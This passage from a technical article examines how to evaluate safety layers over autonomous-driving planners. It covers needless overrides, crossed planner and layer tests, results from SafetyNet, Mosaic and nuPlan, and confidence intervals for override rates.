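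The number of rejections counted as needless depends on the standard used. Pek and Althoff judged 47 of the 101 rejections in their Munich drive justified. If only collisions count, all 101 were needless, because the driver finished without a crash and without the layer's help.

When the layer overrides the planner, the passengers feel the braking, the journey takes longer, and the car behind has to react, whether or not the override was necessary. The objection is a good defence of the layer's design, but needless overrides should still be counted because of these effects.

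To find which needless overrides the developer could remove, the tester can run one more copy in which the other road users do the worst thing that the layer's assumptions allow. If this copy ends in a crash, the guarantee required the override. If it ends well, the layer was probably more cautious than its assumptions required, and a better check might accept the plan without weakening the proof. The tester should keep this result separate from the main classification.

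### The effect of rare unsafe proposals

Even a very good safety layer can produce mostly needless refusals if unsafe proposals are rare. Suppose 0.1% of proposals are unsafe and the layer catches all of them, but it refuses 2% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, it refuses all 100 unsafe ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 safe ones. These 2,098 refusals are about 2.1% of all proposals, and about 95% of the refusals are needless.

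In general, if u is the unsafe share, c the share of unsafe proposals caught and f the share of safe proposals refused, then

refusal rate = uc + (1 − u)f

needless share = (1 − u)f / (uc + (1 − u)f)

The table assumes that the layer catches every unsafe proposal:

| Unsafe proposals | Safe proposals refused | Refusal rate | Needless share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 2% | 6.9% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2.1% | 95% |
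| 0.01% | 2% | 2.0% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 50% |

Once a planner is fairly good, the refusal rate depends mostly on how often the layer refuses safe proposals. Reducing the planner's unsafe proposals from 0.1% to 0.01% barely changes the refusal rate, while reducing the layer's false refusals from 2% to 0.1% cuts it by about 90%.

A small chance of a needless refusal in each cycle also adds up over a drive. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false intervention in T steps as 1 − (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance at each step. If p is 2%, a 15-second scenario of 150 cycles has about a 95% chance of at least one false intervention. The formula assumes the cycles are independent, but in practice a phantom obstacle often causes a run of refusals, so they would be concentrated in fewer scenarios.

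### Needless stops in Perception Simplex

Perception Simplex puts a verified layer over a complete driving system. The layer brakes if its laser-based detector finds an obstacle that the main software has missed and the car could hit.

Bansal and colleagues tested it in 2,400 simulated approaches to a vehicle in the car's path, with starting speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and distances from 10 to 100 m. They ran the main software alone, the car braking from the start, and the full system with injected detection faults. The detector's limits gave a guaranteed safe speed of 17.71 m/s, about 64 km/h. The full system did as well as immediate braking below that speed but had more collisions above it.

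Another test had an obstacle in the adjacent lane and no injected faults. The safety layer caused some extra braking but had little effect on the car's overall speed. The effect can be much larger when the main software fails to detect an obstacle beside the car's lane, because the layer has no information about where the lanes are.

In *Synergistic Simplex* (May 2026), Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer use lane positions from the learned driving system. The layer brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores those further away.

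The researchers tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, using an end-to-end driving model called TransFuser++. The scenes had one parked obstacle, no other traffic, clear weather and good roads. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded the model's actions on an empty road and replayed those actions with the obstacle present. They ran each of three systems ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in a nearby lane, for 60 runs in total.

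| System | Obstacle in lane: collisions per run | Obstacle in lane: routes completed | Nearby lane: collisions per run | Nearby lane: routes completed | Nearby lane: mean time, completed runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Learned agent alone | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 10.53 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 15.30 s |
| Layer with lane information | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 15.14 s |

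The runs without a layer work much like the copies in the branching procedure. The agent always crashed in them when the obstacle was in its lane, so the layer's stops there were necessary. When the obstacle was in a nearby lane, the same kind of replayed driving passed it safely every time, so Perception Simplex stopped needlessly in nine of ten runs. Adding lane information reduced the needless stops to three, in which the lane estimate placed the obstacle slightly inside the car's lane. A count of emergency stops alone would not have separated the necessary ones from the needless ones.

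The layer with lane information was still about 4.6 seconds slower than the unprotected agent, because releasing the throttle adds time even when it avoids a full stop. The Perception Simplex time comes from a single completed run.

Using lane information also adds a risk. The proof still holds if only obstacle detection fails, but the layer may now be misled if lane detection fails too. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault causes a system failure directly, f₂ the same chance for an obstacle-detection fault, and f₃ the chance that a lane fault misleads the layer. If both detectors are faulty, the chances of a system failure are:

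learned agent alone: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂

Perception Simplex: f₁

layer with lane information: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

If all three values are 0.5, these come to 75%, 50% and 62.5%. Bansal and colleagues say that neither proof covers this case, and they assume correct lane detection in the tests. They also treat lane and obstacle detection as independent. But one model produces both outputs from the same sensors, so a problem such as glare might affect both.

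The test is too small to support a general completion rate. Seven successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A system that crashes in one run out of ten could easily go ten runs without a collision, so confidence in the layer has to come mainly from the proof. The proof assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are either stationary or moving away from the car.

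The design also limits what the completion figures can show. Every run ended when emergency braking brought the car to a full stop, so no system could stop for the obstacle in its lane and then drive around it. The replayed actions came from an empty road and could not show how the model would respond after an override.

In a separate test in the nuPlan simulator, the layer sent the obstacle's position to a different planner and triggered a replan. The car completed 29 of 39 runs in which the obstacle was in its lane. This suggests that a mismatch between planner and layer can cause needless stops, but Bansal and colleagues do not report the same test of that planner without the messages.

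### Permissive and cautious settings on a race track

Whether the same caution is necessary can depend on the conditions. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026), Borquez and Fisac tested this in October with a simulated small racing car. Its learned planner had trained on tracks with gentle left-hand corners, but the test tracks had much sharper corners, including right turns.

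Like Wang's layer, this one limits how quickly the car may use up its spare distance and corrects proposals by projection. The distance here is the car's clearance from the track boundary along the best of three emergency stops: straight, full left or full right. The setting γ is the largest fraction of this clearance the car may lose in one step. With 1 m of clearance, the cautious setting of γ = 0.08 allows a loss of 8 cm in one step, while the permissive setting of 0.55 allows 55 cm.

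A third version adjusts γ during the drive. A second neural network, trained on the planner's sensor data, reconstructs each new observation. A large reconstruction error means the scene is unfamiliar, so the layer lowers γ and becomes more cautious.

The layer assumes a friction coefficient of 1.05. Borquez and Fisac treat every setting as certified under that assumption. They also tested the car at 0.6 without telling the layer, with 60 laps for each combination:

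| Layer | Assumed friction: crashes | Assumed friction: lap time | Low friction: crashes | Low friction: lap time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| Cautious, γ = 0.08 | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Permissive, γ = 0.55 | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adjusted by confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

At the assumed friction, the cautious setting added 1 second per lap and prevented no more crashes than the permissive one, so its extra caution was needless there. But at low friction, the permissive setting crashed in 10 laps and timed out in 2, while the cautious one completed all 60. A tester who branched overrides only at the assumed friction might recommend a setting that crashes on a slippery track.

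The adjusted version avoided the crashes and was slightly faster than both fixed settings. But the network that estimates confidence cannot measure friction. Its confidence estimate fell at sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and low friction was also most dangerous there. On an icy corner with a familiar shape, the estimate might stay high and leave the safety layer permissive.

Borquez and Fisac call the results preliminary. They report crashes and lap times but no override rate, so the experiment measures how much caution slowed the laps but not how many overrides caused the slowdown.

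## Finding out whether the planner or the fallback produced the result

A car that drives 1,000 km without a collision may have a good planner, or a bad one whose mistakes the safety layer caught in time. Counting only the necessary overrides doesn't show which is true, because a single one may have prevented the only crash the car would have had. To find out, a tester has to run a different planner with the same safety layer, and also run the original planner with the layer switched off.

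### Crossing two planners with the layer on and off

The crossed test needs a strong planner, usually the one under evaluation, and a weak one. The weak planner might be trained on far less data, or it might be a trivial rule, such as holding the current speed along the lane. A trivial planner should at least propose moving, since one that proposes standing still will rarely hit anything. Both planners drive the same scenarios with the safety layer on and with it off.

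Suppose the four runs give these collisions per 1,000 km:

| | Layer off | Layer on |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strong planner | 20 | 2 |
| Trivial planner | 300 | 3 |

With the safety layer on, the strong planner has 2 collisions per 1,000 km and a trivial planner has 3. The strong planner's low rate therefore reflects the layer and is not evidence that the strong planner is good. If the trivial planner had 60 collisions per 1,000 km with the layer on, the strong planner would deserve much of the credit for the low rate.

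The credit each part gets for the fall from 300 collisions to 2 depends on which is added first. Adding the layer first removes 297 collisions and leaves 1 for the strong planner to remove. Adding the strong planner first removes 280 and leaves 18 for the layer. Averaging the two orders credits the layer with 157.5 and the planner with 140.5, but these averages don't predict what happens if a developer removes either one, so the four original figures are more useful.

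The test also needs repeating for each outcome. If the strong planner completes 95% of its routes with the layer on and the trivial one completes 30%, the completion rate depends mostly on the planner, even though the collision rate reflects the layer.

### Splitting the result by who was driving

A tester who has only one log, from the complete system, can still split it by which component was in control:

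R = (1 − q)·r_p + q·r_f

Here R is the overall collision rate, q is the share of driving time under override, and r_p and r_f are the collision rates while the planner and the fallback controller are driving. Suppose a vehicle has 10 collisions in 1,000 hours, and the fallback drives for 50 of those hours. If 6 collisions happen under the planner and 4 under the fallback, r_p is 6/950, or about 0.006 per hour, and r_f is 4/50, or 0.08 per hour. The fallback looks about 13 times as dangerous as the planner.

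The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is unfair to the fallback. The fallback takes over when the planner has already brought the car close to something, and some of its four collisions may have been unavoidable by then. The planner gets the car back after the fallback has slowed it and opened a gap, so the planner's low collision rate is partly due to the fallback. The same planner might have 200 collisions in 1,000 hours if it drove alone.

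Attributing each collision to the component that caused the danger would correct some of this, but would still leave out the collisions the layer prevented. Branching the simulation at each override can estimate those, but only from situations the vehicle reached with the layer on. Running the planner alone shows where it would have gone without the layer.

### SafetyNet with the layer on and off

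*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) reports an early and unusually complete set of these runs. Its learned planner imitated human drivers in Palo Alto and San Francisco. A rule-based layer checked each planned trajectory against the vehicle's physical limits, traffic rules, and the predicted paths of other road users. If a trajectory failed, the layer generated alternatives that kept a speed, kept a distance or stopped. It discarded those that failed the same checks and executed the remaining one closest to the planner's trajectory.

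The team refers to "safety and legality guarantees", but the collision check relies on predicting what other people will do, and the layer is not verified.

For the simulations, the team used 80 hours of recorded driving that it had kept out of training, cut into 25-second scenes. The other road users followed their recorded paths but could change speed to avoid a collision. With the planner that had learned from 300 hours of driving, the results were:

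| Events per 1,000 miles | Planner alone | Planner with layer | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Discomfort braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passiveness | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |
| Deviation from route | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |

A collision here means coming within 5 cm of a road user, an obstacle or the road boundary, so some of these events would not have been crashes. Passiveness means travelling at least 5 m/s slower than the recorded car while behind it. Vitelli and colleagues consider the rise in passiveness a necessary trade-off for fewer collisions.

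They also varied the planner, which completes the crossed test. Training on 300 hours instead of 5 cut its error in predicting the human driver's position, averaged over 4 seconds, from 2.52 to 1.18 m. Without the layer, planners trained on less than 50 hours had far more collisions, and some stood still. With the layer on, collisions stayed close to zero whether the planner had learned from 5 hours or 300, so the low collision rate was mainly due to the layer.

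On more than 150 miles of public roads in San Francisco, with safety drivers on board, the layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. Vitelli and colleagues take this as confirmation that the planner drives safely more than 90% of the time. That may be true, but it is a weak claim, because the car's safety can depend mostly on the layer even if the layer is rarely in control. At the simulated rate of 91.5 collisions per 1,000 miles, the planner alone would have had about 14 in 150 miles. If the car averaged 15 mph and each collision took 3 seconds of override to prevent, the layer would have needed control for 42 seconds out of 10 hours, or roughly 0.1% of the time.

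Most of the 7.9% was therefore probably for something other than an imminent crash. In the simulations, the main causes of overrides were:

- leaving the drivable surface
- touching the predicted path of another road user
- keeping too short a gap
- changing the steering too abruptly
- touching a static obstacle

The layer's limits on acceleration and jerk were usually set for comfort, so some overrides enforced a smooth ride. The team examined the failures by hand and found that the planner cut corners too closely and treated large vehicles as ordinary-sized, which in one example led it towards a bus. The planner also sometimes failed to give way to oncoming traffic near traffic lights. The team traced that fault to the artificial disturbances it had added to the car's position during training.

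A few of the planner's failures got past the safety layer, which didn't limit how close the car could drive to a lane boundary or fully allow for errors in predicting other road users' behavior. In one simulated failure, the planner's trajectory had taken the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The fallback then could not keep a comfortable distance to the side. Attributing results to whichever component was in control would assign this failure to the fallback, although the planner had chosen the car's position and the layer had accepted it.

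### A planner that ignored other traffic

The weakest planner in a crossed test can be one that ignores other road users. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues put such a planner under a verified safety layer in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), using critical urban scenes recorded from real traffic. The vehicle still executed only legally safe trajectories. In his thesis, Pek reports the same outcome for planners that ignored other road users and for planners that used machine learning.

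This is strong evidence that the layer works, but it also limits what a developer can claim about any planner under it. A clean safety record does not show that a planner can handle traffic if a planner that ignores traffic gets the same record under the same layer. The planners may still differ in how smoothly they drive and how soon they arrive.

### Two papers from 2022 that tried to rely less on a fallback

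*Safe Real-World Autonomous Driving by Learning to Predict and Plan* (Pini, Perone and colleagues, 2022) argues that a hand-written fallback limits what a learned planner can gain from more data. Like Vitelli and colleagues, the team worked at Woven Planet, but they lacked the original SafetyNet code, so they built their own version. They compared it with SafePathNet, a network that proposes ten trajectories with a probability for each. A hand-written cost function then favours probable trajectories and penalises those that collide with another road user's predicted path.

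In about 580 miles of simulation, they found these rates per 1,000 miles:

| System | Contacts | Discomfort braking | Passiveness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SafetyNet-style planner alone | 71 | 45 | 85 |
| The same planner with the fallback layer | 42 | 284 | 737 |
| SafePathNet | 44 | 69 | 133 |

The layer again reduced contacts, from roughly 41 to 24 in the distance driven, but discomfort braking rose sixfold, whereas SafetyNet found a 92% fall. Part of the reason may be that SafetyNet's planner braked harshly by itself, which gave its layer more harsh braking to remove. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two systems also differ with their layers on, with 24 discomfort events per 1,000 miles in one paper and 284 in the other. The layers, the simulators or the counting rules must have differed too. A fallback's effect on comfort is therefore best treated as specific to the planner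 and layer tested.

SafePathNet chooses among its own proposals, so it has no overrides, but a hand-written collision cost still influences the choice. In a separate simulation, adding that cost cut the events Pini and colleagues counted from 300 to 183 per 1,000 miles. For a network that proposed only one trajectory, the rate stayed at 298. For a network that had not learned sensible probabilities, it fell from 571 to 359. The cost therefore helped only when the network offered alternatives, and the rate was lowest when the network also ranked them well. Unlike SafetyNet's collision rate, the figure of 183 reflects both the network and the hand-written cost. It also contains some noise, since replaying the recorded human drives gave close to 100 events per 1,000 miles because of errors in the recorded positions.

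*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington et al., 2022) describes its system, DriveIRL, as "less reliant on a fallback layer" than SafetyNet. A hand-written generator usually proposes 50 to 150 trajectories, a filter removes the unsafe ones, and a learned model scores the rest. Because this masking removes unsafe trajectories before the model scores them, there are no overrides to count, and the useful evidence comes from comparing runs with and without the filter.

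The rule-based filter tests each candidate trajectory by assuming that the car follows it for 1 second and then brakes firmly, while everyone else brakes at 3.5 m/s². The candidate passes if the gap ahead never falls below 1.5 m. Phan-Minh and colleagues describe this as a kind of recursive safety guarantee, but the guarantee fails if the car ahead brakes much harder than assumed.

They tested the system on 3,000 replayed scenarios of 10 seconds. Lower is better for collisions and tailgating, and higher is better for progress and comfort:

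| Planner | Collisions | Tailgating | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Learned scorer with filter | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.971 | 0.815 |
| Learned scorer without filter | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.986 | 0.830 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.987 | 0.898 |
| Constant speed along the lane | 0.161 | 0.166 | 0.902 | 0.992 |

These results support the claim quite well. Even without the filter, the learned scorer collided far less than a trivial planner and slightly less than the Intelligent Driver Model. The table covers three of the four combinations of scorer (learned or trivial) and filter (on or off). It lacks a trivial scorer behind the same filter, such as one that always takes the fastest surviving trajectory.

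Switching off the filter doesn't remove all the hand-written safety measures, because the generator still offers only drivable trajectories that return to the route. Some of the scorer's good driving without the filter also came from training with it. The team used the filter to remove possibly unsafe trajectories before choosing the example for the scorer to imitate. When they skipped that step, the collision figure in their ablation tests rose from 0.001 to 0.036.

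On the Las Vegas Strip, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the filter and 6.9 of 8.5 miles with it, or about 80% both times. Most takeovers were in areas where the operator had to drive anyway. The operator took over for undesired behaviour twice without the filter and never with it, which is too few events to show a difference between the two versions.

### PDM-Hybrid and the first two seconds

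The same attribution problem arises in nuPlan, a widely used simulator and benchmark built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. It scores each 15-second scenario from 0 to 100. A collision that is the planner's fault can reduce the score to zero, while progress and comfort count towards a weighted average. Other vehicles repeat their recorded movements in non-reactive tests and follow the Intelligent Driver Model in reactive ones. Val14, a common test set, has 1,118 scenarios. The planners receive a detailed map and the positions of nearby objects, so the scores don't measure how well they would cope with live sensor data.

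Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built two planners that show how misleading a hybrid's score can be. PDM-Closed is purely rule-based. It combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane to make 15 proposals, simulates each one, and picks the best using a hand-written score. If even the best proposal is predicted to collide within 2 seconds, it brakes hard.

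PDM-Hybrid adds a neural network that corrects the later part of the chosen trajectory:

w_hybrid(t) = w_closed(t) for t ≤ 2 s

w_hybrid(t) = w_closed(t) + learned offset(t) for t > 2 s

where w(t) is the planned position t seconds ahead. The controller in nuPlan uses only the first 2 seconds of each plan before a new one arrives, so the learned correction never affects the car's motion.

Both planners therefore scored 93 in non-reactive traffic and 92 in reactive traffic. However, the correction raised the open-loop score from 44 to 84. This score measures how closely the plan matches what the human driver did over 8 seconds. When Dauner and colleagues let the network correct the plan from the start, the open-loop score reached 87, but the score in reactive traffic fell to 58.

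An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which averaged the two driving scores and the open-loop score. Dauner and colleagues point out that the hybrid performs the same manoeuvres as PDM-Closed, so someone who saw only the challenge entry might have wrongly credited the network with excellent driving.

### What rule-based selection adds to learned planners

Later hybrids usually work the other way round, with a network proposing trajectories and rules helping to choose or refine them. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) describes one example, PLUTO, a planner trained by imitation that produces several trajectories, each with a learned confidence. A separate module simulates the trajectories, scores them for comfort, compliance with traffic rules and time to collision, and picks one by combining those scores with the confidence.

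Choosing among a learned planner's own proposals is not an override, because the vehicle still executes something the planner proposed. It is still hard to tell what produced a good score, which could come from the proposals or from the rules that picked among them.

Published Val14 scores exist for three planners both with and without the rules. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) lists both scores for Diffusion Planner and FlowDrive. PLUTO's score without the rules comes from *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), and its score with them comes from *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026).

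| Planner | Non-reactive, learned only | Non-reactive, with rules | Reactive, learned only | Reactive, with rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PLUTO | 88.9 | 92.9 | 78.1 | 89.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 94.3 | 82.4 | 92.9 |
| FlowDrive | 91.2 | 94.8 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| PDM-Closed (rules only) | – | 92.8 | – | 92.1 |

Some papers give 82.8 instead of 82.4 for Diffusion Planner's reactive score without rules, which makes no difference here.

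The rules add about 4 points in non-reactive traffic and 8 to 12 in reactive traffic. They also narrow the spread of reactive scores from 7.3 points to 3.3. The two best hybrids score within a point of PDM-Closed, which has no learned part. A reactive score of 93 on this test is therefore weak evidence of how well the network drives.

*Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025), which introduced Diffusion Planner, added an existing refinement module without tuning it. *Plan-R1* (2025) did the same with another learned planner and scored 94.7 and 93.5 on two tests, both within 0.7 points of Diffusion Planner. The two planners had already matched each other in non-reactive traffic without the module, which weakens the evidence that the module made their scores similar.

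High scores for rule-based selection may also reflect how nuPlan calculates them. Dauner and colleagues say that PDM-Closed ranks its proposals with a function that closely resembles the benchmark's metrics, so it tends to pick proposals that the benchmark will score highly. The recorded human drives score only 93.5 in non-reactive traffic and 80.3 in reactive traffic, so a planner that beats them by a few points doesn't necessarily drive better than a person.

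On the harder scenarios of Test14-hard, the learned part seems to matter more. Look lists a reactive score of 69.2 for Diffusion Planner alone, 75.2 for PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, and 82.0 for Diffusion Planner with refinement. Since the hybrid beats both, the learned proposals are probably giving the rules better options. However, researchers built this set from scenarios that PDM-Closed handles badly, so it favours planners that fail in different ways from PDM-Closed.

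### Two planners under one shared check

Le Large and colleagues came closest to running the crossed test on nuPlan. Their system, Mosaic, takes one trajectory from PDM-Closed and one from FlowDrive*, which is FlowDrive with rule-based selection. A shared check rejects any trajectory that would cause an at-fault collision within 2 seconds if other road users kept their current velocity. Mosaic then picks the passing trajectory with the better hand-written score, or brakes at 8 m/s² if neither passes. The team calls the check a verifier, but it is rule-based and has no formal proof.

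The results on Val14 in reactive traffic were:

| Configuration | At-fault collisions | Score | Time steps with emergency braking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both planners, no check | 40 | 92.8 | – |
| PDM-Closed with shared check | 17 | 92.4 | 0.14% |
| FlowDrive* with shared check | 15 | 93.4 | 0.31% |
| Both planners with shared check | 16 | 94.2 | 0.12% |

With the check on, the number of collisions was nearly the same whichever planner drove. Le Large and colleagues conclude that the check provides the safety, while choosing between planners improves the score. This is another case where a large drop in collisions came with very little emergency braking, which took up only 197 of 166,806 time steps in the full system.

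The conclusion is plausible, but neither planner was tested alone with every check off. Both are strong, so their similar collision counts, 15 and 17, might partly reflect similar ability. Running a trivial planner under the same check would have been a harder test. The team also judged that no planner could have avoided 10 of the 16 remaining collisions, because the car started in a hopeless position or the recording contained phantom objects, so the choice of planner could affect few of them.

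Mosaic also shows that a planner can supply most of the driving without usually having the better proposal. Mosaic executed PDM-Closed's trajectory in 28.8% of steps and FlowDrive*'s in 18.6% because it scored higher than the other. In the remaining 52.6%, the two tied, and Mosaic picked FlowDrive*'s by default. FlowDrive* therefore supplied about 71% of the driving, mostly through ties. If FlowDrive* counts as the learned planner, the 28.8% are overrides, even though its proposal had often passed the check in those steps.

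Credit for the crossed results can't always be divided between the parts either. On ten scenarios with crashed cars blocking the road, each planner alone scored zero with the shared check, and the two planners together scored 29.8.

### Learned planners without rules in 2026

Learned planners compare much better with rule-based ones than they did in 2023, when *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* introduced PlanTF, the only learned planner in its comparison to beat the simple Intelligent Driver Model. By 2026, some planners with no rule-based selection match PDM-Closed on Val14. Among the purely learned planners in Le Large and colleagues' table, GIGAFLOW has the best reactive score, 93.8, against 92.1 for PDM-Closed. GIGAFLOW learned by driving against copies of itself in simulation and never trained on nuPlan's recordings. Its code is closed, so the result is hard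 for others to check. CaRL, another planner trained by trial and error, scores 91.3 in non-reactive and 90.6 in reactive traffic.

Planners that imitate recorded drivers tend to do worse when traffic reacts. *RAD-LAD* (2026) says many leading learned planners still struggle to match PDM-Closed's reliability. It adds that benchmarks of rare situations partly reflect the design limits of PDM-Closed, so low scores there don't show that rule-based planning in general has failed. Intent2Drive, a system in *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) that takes passengers' wishes into account, scores 93.0 in non-reactive traffic, slightly above PDM-Closed, but only 84.1 in reactive traffic.

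Averages can hide this weakness. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports a mean of 85.6 over six nuPlan settings, against 84.5 for PDM-Closed. Its stated gains over Diffusion Planner imply reactive scores of about 87.1 on Val14 and 74.6 on Test14-hard, below PDM-Closed's 92.1 and 75.2. Its higher mean must come from the other four settings, including non-reactive Test14-hard, where PDM-Closed scores only 65.1.

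Leaving rules out altogether helps make comparisons of learning methods fair. *Learning from Mistakes* does this by excluding planners whose scores rely heavily on rule-based post-processing or trajectory repair.

Look applied the planner swap to UniAD, a learned driving model that goes from camera images to a trajectory. It froze UniAD's perception and replaced only the planner, using each of sixteen textbook methods in turn, in a simulator that renders camera images from reconstructed real drives. Nine of the sixteen scored higher than UniAD's own planner. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 and completed the route in 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car.

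Look concludes that the planner, not perception, caused those 31 crashes. This is probably right for most of them, but the two cars saw different images once their paths separated, so the frozen perception may have had easier images to process in one run than in the other. The remaining 151 crashes don't prove that perception was at fault, since the textbook planner could have failed for reasons unrelated to perception.

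Look also cites an earlier study, NeuroNCAP, in which a simple braking rule using UniAD's detections scored higher than UniAD's planner. Testing that rule is close to a fallback-only run, and it is an easy baseline to run for any learned planner that is claimed to be safe.

### Judging only the whole system

Whether the planner or the safety layer produced the result arguably doesn't matter for deciding whether to release a vehicle. A pedestrian is equally safe whichever one stopped the car. The Simplex design is based on the assumption that the complex controller may be bad, so a layer that makes a bad planner safe is working as intended. Vitelli and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a team can put immature planners on the road safely and so develop them faster. On this view, a regulator should test the complete vehicle and leave engineers to work out how much the planner and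 the layer each contributed.

The argument is right about collisions in the conditions the tests cover. It is especially strong for a developer with a verified layer, because if the proof holds for any planner, the guarantee doesn't depend on the planner's quality. But a release decision also has to consider how the vehicle drives and what happens when the layer's assumptions fail.

A safety layer can make the ride more or less comfortable. Pek's user studies with a cruise control system suggest that passengers felt safer and more comfortable with the verified layer, while Pini and colleagues found six times as much harsh braking with their rule-based one. A test of the complete vehicle would show the harsh braking, but the developer would still need the separate runs to know which part to fix.

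A planner can have fewer collisions but also make less progress. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) tested a layer that refines a learned planner's trajectories and controls how the car follows them. On 36 simulated routes, the full version had 10 collisions and completed 22 routes. Without the term that rewards progress, it had 2 collisions but completed 15 routes. Someone judging by collisions alone would pick the second version. In Look's experiment, all sixteen textbook planners had fewer collisions per step than UniAD's planner, but only the best two also got further along the route.

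A layer doesn't have to slow the car down, though. Over 220 routes with a learned planner called VAD, the same refinement layer reduced collisions from 117 to 97 and raised the average share of each route completed by 15.8 percentage points. Because the cars drove further, collisions per kilometre fell proportionally more than the total number of collisions, from 8.19 to 5.62.

The strongest reason to test the planner separately is that every safety layer has gaps. SafetyNet's layer did not limit how close the car drove to the lane boundary, and Le Large and colleagues traced four of Mosaic's remaining collisions to noisy perception and the assumption that other road users keep a constant velocity. Even a verified layer protects the car only while its assumptions hold. When the layer fails to protect the car, the planner's output may be all that prevents a crash, and a planner trained with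 the layer on may have learned to depend on it.

Suppose one planner alone would cause 90 collisions per 1,000 miles and another would cause 9, and a safety layer prevents 95% of each planner's collisions. The rates with the layer are 4.5 and 0.45. Both would look close to zero on a graph that also shows the unprotected planners, but the first car would crash ten times as often. SafetyNet's rate with its layer, 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, is still one collision every 217 miles. A developer who wants to rely on the layer alone should therefore run both planners in conditions that break the layer's assumptions, such as a car ahead that brakes harder than the layer allows for or an obstacle that the sensors miss.

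## Stating the uncertainty and reporting the rate

A car that averages 4.5 collisions per 1,000 miles has about an even chance of finishing a 150-mile test without one, while a car that averages 0.45 has about a 93% chance. One clean test is therefore weak evidence of which car was tested. Overrides are more common than collisions, so a short test records more of them, but chance still affects the count. A published override rate needs an interval showing how large that effect could be.

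### An interval for 24 episodes

The invented 30-minute drive had 24 override episodes in 15 km, or 1.6 per km. Another 15 km on the same roads with the same software might have 18 episodes or 31. The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that episodes occur independently and at a constant average rate.

The exact 95% interval for the expected number of episodes has two ends. At the lower end, a count of 24 or more would have a probability of only 2.5%. At the upper end, a count of 24 or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%. A spreadsheet can find both from the chi-squared distribution:

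lower end = ½ χ²(0.025; 2n) = 15.4 episodes

upper end = ½ χ²(0.975; 2n + 2) = 35.7 episodes

where n is the number of episodes and the last number in each bracket is the degrees of freedom. Dividing by 15 km gives 1.03 to 2.38 episodes per km.

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as much driving. With 96 episodes in 60 km, the rate would still be 1.6 per km and the interval would be 1.30 to 1.95.

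Counting the 60 unmerged runs instead of the 24 episodes gives a rate of 4.0 per km, with an interval of 3.05 to 5.15. Relative to the rate, this interval is narrower than the one for episodes, but the extra precision is false because chattering split single hazards into several runs that are not independent.

### What zero overrides can support

If the true rate is r per km, the chance of driving N km without an override is e^(−rN). That chance falls to 5% when rN = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. A tester who sees no overrides in N km can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/N.

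For a 15 km drive with no overrides, the upper bound on the override rate is 0.2 per km, so the safety layer might still override the planner every 5 km on average. Supporting a claim of less than one override per 1,000 km takes 3,000 km of driving without an override. If one override occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/N, where N is the distance driven in km, and supporting the same claim takes 4,700 km.

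The bound applies only to the software version tested and the kind of driving in the test. Driving 3,000 km on a motorway in summer without an override is weak evidence about the override rate on city streets in snow.

A count of zero can also mean that the logger was broken, or that the layer masks actions and so never overrides anything. Feeding the layer a few deliberately bad proposals before the test would rule out a broken logger.

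### Why 18,000 cycles are not 18,000 observations

The safety layer overrode the planner in 900 of the 18,000 cycles in the invented drive, or 5%. If every cycle were an independent trial, the 95% interval would be 4.7% to 5.3%, which looks very precise for half an hour of driving.

But a cycle that follows an override is very likely to be another override, because the same van is still in the way a tenth of a second later. The 900 cycles came from 24 episodes averaging 37.5 cycles each. If all episodes had that length and only their number varied by chance, the interval would be 3.2% to 7.4%, nearly seven times as wide. Episode lengths also vary, which widens the interval further.

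Episodes can also depend on each other. Rain, heavy traffic or a badly mapped district can raise the rate for a whole drive. Suppose ten drives of 15 km each have 24, 2, 31, 5, 18, 1, 40, 9, 6 and 14 episodes. That makes 150 episodes in 150 km, or 1.0 per km, and the Poisson interval is 0.85 to 1.17. But under the Poisson model, the variance in episodes per drive should be about 15, the same as the mean, and here it is 173. An interval based on the actual spread between drives runs from 0.37 to 1.63.

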